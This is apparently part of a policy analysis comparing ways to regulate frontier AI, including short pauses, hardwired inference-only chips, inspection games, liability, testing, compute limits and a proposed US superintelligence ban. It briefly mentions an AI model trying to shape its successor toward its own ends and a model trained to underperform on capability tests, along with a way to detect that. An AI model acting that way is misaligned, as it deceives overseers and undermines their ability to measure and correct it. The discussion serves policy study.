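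It is less clear why a follower would agree to a mutual pause, since it would stay in second place. France and China, for example, finished their nuclear tests before they signed a test ban. China might accept a pause if it feared losing control of AI as much as Americans do, or if it expected to fall further behind in an open race. Chip controls strengthen the second reason, but they also make China more suspicious.

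### What an agreement adds, and why it may not last

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown in the United States alone can gain at most about a year, while an agreement with China could gain years and possibly decades. An agreement would be harder to set up, because the two governments would have to find auditors they both trusted and each would have to worry that the other had hidden chips. Without preparation, both might have to switch off most of their AI chips, because neither could be sure how the other was using its chips.

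Gan uses a simple game to work out how good the inspections would have to be. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly races while the other pauses. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of being caught removes the temptation, because cheating then yields an average of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as pausing. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

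Inspections become more expensive the longer a pause lasts. If both countries keep adding chips, a secret programme can catch up faster, so inspectors have to find a breach sooner. In Gan's example, China could catch up with the paused American frontier in 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, in 8.6 months if it began after one year, and in 5.7 months if it began after two. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than the pause is worth to either country. The agreement could last almost 32 months if inspections were half as expensive, but it could not begin if they were twice as expensive.

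The payoffs are invented, so the month 19 figure shouldn't be used for planning. Gan also points out that in his example, a cheating China would pass the frozen frontier but still not be the first to build AI that outperforms top experts, because American research would be so much faster after the restart. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Still, the general point holds for any long pause that lets chips accumulate, including the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's own scenario.

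### The hardwired pause

Twenty-six researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause in October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips only for inference, which means running a finished model. Wesley Holliday, a co-author of the report, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, and that makers could set them up to run only models that had passed safety standards. One version would build an approved model's weights permanently into the chip.

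Companies could then keep selling AI services while nobody trained a better model. Once there were enough inference-only chips, governments would phase out the old ones, so a country that left the agreement could not use them to start a new race. This would remove much of the cause of Gan's problem, because the number of chips that could power a secret programme would fall instead of growing.

Writing in Mint, three of the authors say the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is doing so, but not that they trust each other.

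Chip production is the easiest part of AI development to control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on a single German supplier for their mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says this concentration makes monitoring feasible, and that a hidden factory could not produce frontier AI chips today. China has tried hard to build its own supply chain but still needs foreign components.

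*The Closing Window* (2026) considers chips that companies have already sold much harder to track than new production. Krueger, a co-author of the hardwired pause report, says that governments could locate more than 99.9% of those chips. William Fithian, another co-author, says that such expensive equipment leaves records in sales and tax documents.

The exact percentage of chips that inspectors miss matters a great deal. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. For a rough sense of scale, estimated American production in 2026 is 6.89 million chips. Missing 0.1% of them could leave a cheat with about 7,000, far too few for a similar training run, but missing 2% could leave about 138,000, which would be enough. The world's total stock is larger than one year's production, so the census would have to be even more complete than this suggests.

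Better training methods would weaken the pause every year. If the number of chips needed for a given result halved each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 100 after ten years. Those 100 chips would only match the best models from when the pause began, and going well beyond them would take more. But inspectors would be looking for something the size of a server room instead of one of the world's largest data centres. The three writers in Mint accept that this could make a breach easier to hide.

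Controls on chips also cannot stop people from thinking of better AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a country could develop such methods in secret data centres, which monitoring of declared chips would not reveal. An existing model that is good at AI research could also do some of that research on an inference-only chip. Inspectors might therefore have to check what approved models were being asked to do, which would raise serious privacy concerns.

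Another objection is economic. If nobody may train a new frontier model, the companies that own the approved ones face no new competitors. According to an article in Mint, governments would have to regulate these companies to keep them from exploiting that position.

A hardwired pause also could not begin quickly. Inference-only chips would take time to produce, and until then inspectors would have to verify that ordinary chips were not being used to train new models, with tools that Fithian says are still being developed. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, which might get China interested. If the estimates of the American lead are right, the United States would have less than a year to get that interest before China caught up.

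## How do short measures compare with other ways of regulating AI?

A legislature that wants to make AI safer can choose from at least six tools besides a short pause or deadline. It can require companies to disclose what they do, make them pay for harm, test models before release, demand safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability, tax or limit computing power, or permanently ban superintelligent systems. Six criteria apply to all of them: how soon they take effect, how much the regulator has to know, how much is lost if the risk proves small, how well they protect if it proves large, how easily companies can evade them, and how easily a government can undo them.

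### Transparency and liability

Regulators need little knowledge to use transparency laws, which is why Anthropic supported them first. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure could provide evidence for better laws later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. A transparency law costs little and is easy to repeal, but it cannot stop a dangerous model, and a company can comply by publishing vague documents.

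Liability discourages companies from releasing harmful products because they might have to pay for the damage. AIP's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (2025) covers a Senate bill that would set legal standards for advanced AI products. Courts decide after the harm has happened, so nobody has to predict it in detail. But liability deters least when the possible harm is greatest, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $50 billion, but the expected loss for a company worth $1 trillion is at most $10 billion.

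Liability can also deter innovation when the risk is small. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after companies became wary of a possible extension of product liability.

### Testing before release and capability thresholds

Amodei based his June proposal for testing AI models before release on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Every model above a threshold of computing power would have to pass outside tests covering automated AI research, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

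The AI Futures Project notes that the FAA allows aircraft at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can defend such a figure because they have decades of data on similar aircraft. Nobody has such data for a new frontier model, so an AI tester would have to rely much more on judgement. Building an agency that can make those judgements well probably takes a year or more.

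The United States has only the beginnings of such a system. A June 2026 executive order created a process through which developers can voluntarily share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A Senate bill summarised by BillTrack50 (2025) would set up a federal testing programme that lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it. Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally.

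Capability thresholds burden companies less than universal licensing if the risk is small, because a company must add safeguards only when its model can do something dangerous. They also allow a more precise response. If a company catches a model trying to shape its successor to serve the model's own ends, the AI Futures Project would rather see that model withdrawn than the whole company slowed down.

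The difficulty is measuring the capability. To detect a model trained to do badly on a test, the AI Futures Project suggests training it further on the tested tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears. Even good tests reveal only the dangers that someone has thought to test for.

### Taxes and limits on computing power

A tax on computing power leaves each company to decide how much to use, while a limit caps the amount. The difference is large when a company expects big profits. If a training run costs $1 billion and should earn $5 billion, a 50% tax raises the cost to $1.5 billion and the company still goes ahead. The tax would have to exceed 400% to stop the run, while a limit would stop it regardless of the expected profit.

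Regulators can count chips without understanding what a model can do, so both instruments are fairly quick to apply. The data centre moratorium that Sanders proposed with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez shows what a strict limit might involve. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill covers upgrades as well as new construction. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data centre and could inspect sites and subpoena records to check the data. The bill would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

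Any such limit would hold back harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and better training methods would weaken it each year.

### The Sanders and Casar bill and permanent bans

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would combine a permanent ban on superintelligence, an immediate pause on advanced AI work, and licensing. It defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter, a form of licence, to build or sell advanced AI.

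The pause would be broad. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice 10^25 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But a fixed threshold becomes easier to evade as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10^25 operations today could be trained with fewer than 10^25 in a little over three years.

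Nobody knows how long the pause would last. A president who opposed the department could leave its posts empty, or the Senate could refuse to confirm its leaders, and work on advanced AI would remain illegal in the meantime. The US pause on virus research was also meant to last until a new policy was adopted, with no deadline for adopting one, and it lasted 38 months.

Another difficulty is that the sponsors have defined superintelligence in two ways. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. Under the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. A prosecutor could argue that some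 existing models already meet the first definition, but nobody has built a system that meets the second. Both definitions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, and no one could safely test whether a system has that capability.

The penalties are severe enough to deter most evasion within the United States. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Abroad, the bill relies on treaties, allies and export controls.

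Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill in the same month to prohibit superintelligence, but no government has enacted such a ban. Some campaigners want a moratorium that would be hard to lift. A statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence was safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

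### The instruments compared

The ratings below are rough judgements, and the details of a law could change several of them.

| | Time to take effect | Knowledge the regulator needs | Cost if the risk is small | Protection if the risk is large | Ease of evasion | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | Weeks, if the legal power exists | Little for a full stop, more with exemptions | Low to moderate | Good but brief | Hard for a full stop, easier with exemptions | Ends by itself |
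| Short deadline with a modest target | Months | What companies can already do | Low | Only against the danger it targets | Moderate | Easy |
| Transparency | Months | Little | Low | Weak alone | Easy, through vague reports | Easy |
| Liability | Deters at once, but judgments take years | Little in advance | Moderate | Weak for the largest harms | Moderate | Moderate |
| Testing or licensing | A year or more | A great deal | Moderate to high | Good for released models | Moderate | Moderate |
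| Capability thresholds | A year or more | A great deal | Low | Good if the tests work | Moderate | Easy |
| Taxes or limits on computing power | Months for existing chips, years for new data centres | Little about models, much about chips | High for a strict limit | Moderate, and falling as methods improve | Hard at first | Moderate |
| Permanent ban | At once on paper | How to recognise superintelligence | Very high | Best if other countries join | Hard at home, easier abroad | Hard |

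A short pause is quick to impose because a regulator can order it before understanding the danger. Measures that target the danger more precisely take longer to develop. A permanent ban offers the most protection in theory, but it depends on other countries cooperating, and reversing it would mean persuading people who believe that superintelligence threatens their lives.

### When a fixed limit beats a price

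Economists have a standard way of choosing between a tax and a limit. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a planner who sets a price with one who orders a quantity. If the planner knows everything, both instruments give the same result. The results differ when the planner must choose before knowing the producer's costs and cannot change the instrument for some time.

Weitzman's basic model has one producer. Each extra unit costs more than the last and brings less benefit, and uncertainty about costs is unrelated to uncertainty about benefits. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, gives the formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity:

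Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the unknown part of the cost of one more unit. C″ is how quickly that cost rises, and B″, which is negative, is how quickly the benefit of one more unit falls. The price is better if Δ is positive, and the quantity is better if Δ is negative, which happens when the marginal benefit is steeper than the marginal cost. Uncertainty about the benefits does not affect the choice.

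Suppose a regulator believes that eight weeks of safety testing is best for a new model. It can require eight weeks, or it can charge the company for every week of testing the company skips. Each extra week of testing costs the company $1 million more than the week before. The regulator sets the charge to produce eight weeks of testing on average, but the true cost of a week is equally likely to be $2 million higher or lower than expected. Under the charge, the company tests for six weeks if the cost is higher and ten if it is lower. The table shows the average loss compared with the best choice in hindsight.

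| | Benefit of an extra week falls steeply ($4 million per week) | Benefit falls gently ($0.5 million per week) |
|---|---|---|
| Required eight weeks | $0.4 million | $1.3 million |
| Charge for skipped weeks | $6.4 million | $0.3 million |

When the benefit is steep, six weeks leaves serious faults undiscovered and ten weeks adds almost nothing, so a fixed requirement is much better. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering to pay for flights might bring too few planes, which would be disastrous, or more than needed.

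Weitzman's result favours limits on AI if danger rises abruptly at some level of capability, and taxes if it rises smoothly. He also noted that fixed requirements have a practical advantage, because checking whether someone has met a standard can be far cheaper than measuring exactly how much they did. An inspector can more easily tell whether a company trained a model than how much danger the training created.

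International competition does not necessarily change the rule. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, studied places that pollute one another and choose their policies strategically, and found that each should still follow the original formula if their uncertainties are independent. That condition probably fails for AI, because a discovery that makes training cheaper in one country soon does so in others.

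None of this is an argument for a temporary stop, because the basic model covers a single period and the formula holds for small departures from a roughly correct target, while a full stop may be far from that target. But Weitzman pointed out that people must live with a badly chosen instrument until the planner revises it, which is a reason to review any limit early.

### Slowing a technology whose harms are unknown

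*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of a risky new technology over time. Every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If that disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more powerful the technology is. Society does not know at first whether a disaster is coming, but it becomes more optimistic the longer none occurs.

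It is best for society to adopt a new technology slowly at first, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and usually to speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely. Companies left alone adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage.

Faster improvement in a new technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large. Suppose the new technology produces 1.5 times as much as the old one, and a disaster would cause damage worth twice the new technology's output and leave a sector with a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. If a disaster is coming, it has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 5%. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, the sector should adopt it once the probability that a disaster will ever come falls below about 9%. If it improves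 by 4%, the probability has to fall below about 5.5%. Faster improvement makes the later damage larger, and it also means less is lost by waiting, because most of the benefits lie further in the future.

The model offers little support for a brief general stop. With the same 10% arrival rate, someone who starts with a 50% belief in disaster would still put it at 49.7% after six uneventful weeks, but at 27% after ten uneventful years. Acemoglu and Lensman prefer taxes that differ by sector. If a government cannot set those, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. This temporary ban would not stop anyone from improving the technology, which in the model gets better at a fixed rate whether or not anybody uses it.

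The advice also depends on how people learn about harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society discovers harms equally fast no matter how widely it uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans disputes this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people discover harms only by using the technology, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner, and the case for it is stronger when people can easily stop.

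Each assumption fits part of AI. Teachers may learn how chatbots affect pupils only by using them, and a school can stop using them. Testers can find out whether an AI system can break into computers before anyone outside the company uses it, and nobody can recall its weights once thieves have copied them. Together, the two models support early trials of reversible uses and a much slower path for dangerous capabilities.

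### A dangerous cyber model with a three-month lead

Suppose a company finds in internal tests that its newly finished model can break into well-defended computer systems. Its nearest competitor will have a similar model in 90 days. Each regulatory instrument would affect those 90 days differently.

- Under a transparency law, a regulator might learn of the capability too late. New York's summaries of risks from internal use are due quarterly, so news of the test could take almost the whole 90 days to reach the state. California's 15-day limit applies to critical safety incidents, and a test result may not count as one.
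- Liability might not stop the release. Suppose releasing early earns the company $1.5 billion but creates a 20% chance of attacks that cost others $10 billion. The expected harm is $2 billion. If a court would make the company pay in only half of such cases, its expected bill is $1 billion, so it releases the model.
- Testing before release would keep the model from customers until it passed. If testing takes 30 days for everybody, the company can release on day 30 and its competitor on day 120, so the company keeps its three-month lead in the market. It could still use the model internally unless the law also covered that.
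- A capability threshold would require safeguards such as secure storage and limited access before any further use. The delay would last as long as the work did, and the competitor would need the same safeguards.
- A tax or limit on computing power would come too late for this model and would only slow its successor. A rule that reserves computing power for customers would not prevent the company from selling the dangerous model to them.
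- The Sanders and Casar bill would probably have stopped the training run. If the model already existed when the bill became law, skill at hacking alone would not make it superintelligent, but the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks.
- A 60-day hold would keep the model from customers and from capabilities research, while approved security teams used it to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

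A capability threshold combined with a short hold suits this case best. Regulators use the threshold to identify the danger, and the hold gives defenders time before attackers can get similar tools. If the competitor is bound by the same law, it has to wait until day 150. If it is in another country and ignores the law, defenders still have up to 90 days to make repairs with the first model. The hold would do more harm than good if thieves copied the weights during it, so the weights have to be secured first.

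A deadline with a modest target helps only if it comes before the hold. A company that had already secured its model weights under a six-month standard could start the hold at once, instead of spending the first weeks setting up locks and access logs.

### The case that short measures are too weak

Supporters of a ban doubt that a few weeks can make a dangerous technology safe. Sanders compared AI development to a car racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough and "you hit the brakes." PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to allow the training of powerful general systems only if their safety can be guaranteed. If nobody knows how to guarantee it, a pause with a fixed end date will almost certainly end too soon.

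Some people who build the systems agree. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path.

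Researchers have also criticised the measures in Amodei's November essay. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the measures would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would do nothing to prevent a dramatic acceleration (Common Dreams, 2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected to judging models case by case, arguing that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies could continue dangerous development with official approval.

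These critics have a strong case if safety depends on discoveries that may take years. Their argument is weaker against measures with a smaller aim, such as allowing 60 days to repair software. They also need other countries to join. Sanders compares the task with the nuclear talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, cites Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis as saying he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too, but that condition is hard to meet.

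### The case that any slowdown costs too much

The strongest objection to delay is that people need what AI could provide. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, opposed the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that better AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower the cost of living. Its president, Daniel Castro, called the benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative. He favored continuing safety research and testing during development. Amodei wants to slow AI development but shares much of this concern. He entered AI because he expected it to become the best way to find treatments for major diseases.

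The size of the loss depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose the capabilities a measure holds back would be worth $500 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The table shows how much the measure would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe to be worthwhile.

| Delay | Benefits lost | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | $58 billion | 0.06 percentage points |
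| One year | $500 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| Permanent, with future benefits discounted at 5% a year | $10 trillion | 10 percentage points |

Both amounts are invented, and it may make no sense to put a money value on human extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a model by Charles Jones (2023) in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. In that model, whether society should use AI depends on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much consumption can improve their lives. If there is a limit, faster growth is worth less compared with survival.

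Still, the table shows why an objection can be strong against a permanent ban but weak against a six-week pause. On these numbers, someone who thinks a ban would reduce the risk by only one percentage point should reject it, but might accept a pause that reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The objection does apply to a pause that doesn't reduce the risk at all.

In medicine, a short pause in AI development may matter less than delays in drug regulation. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process. Shortening a process of seven and a half years by 10% would save nine months, about six times the length of a six-week pause. If AI produces more drug candidates than regulators can handle, as he expects, some would have to wait even without a pause. A six-week delay could still mean that treatment comes too late for some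 patients.

### What a short measure can support

A short measure is often more useful combined with a slower form of regulation than alone. The clearest example is a hold on new releases while a government builds the capacity to test them. But the hold creates a backlog. Suppose companies finish three frontier models a month and an agency can test one. After a 90-day hold, the agency has tested three models and six are waiting. If it has tripled its capacity by then, it can keep up with new models, but the queue stays at six and each new model waits two months. If it can test four models a month, it still needs another six months to clear the queue. The agency should therefore test the most capable models first and let the others through under simpler rules.

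Limits on computing power can also begin with a stopgap, which in the AI Futures Project's proposal is a full pause. The group thinks it may be better to go straight to the more permanent rules if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

Short deadlines also help courts. If most frontier companies met a standard for protecting model weights by a certain date, a judge would find it easier to call a company careless for failing to meet that standard. A first deadline for publishing test results would give regulators figures they could use to set capability thresholds.

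A short measure is least useful as preparation for a permanent ban. A pause could test whether inspectors can detect secret training, an ability a ban would also require. But it could not show whether superintelligence will ever be safe to build, which legislators must judge when deciding on a permanent ban.
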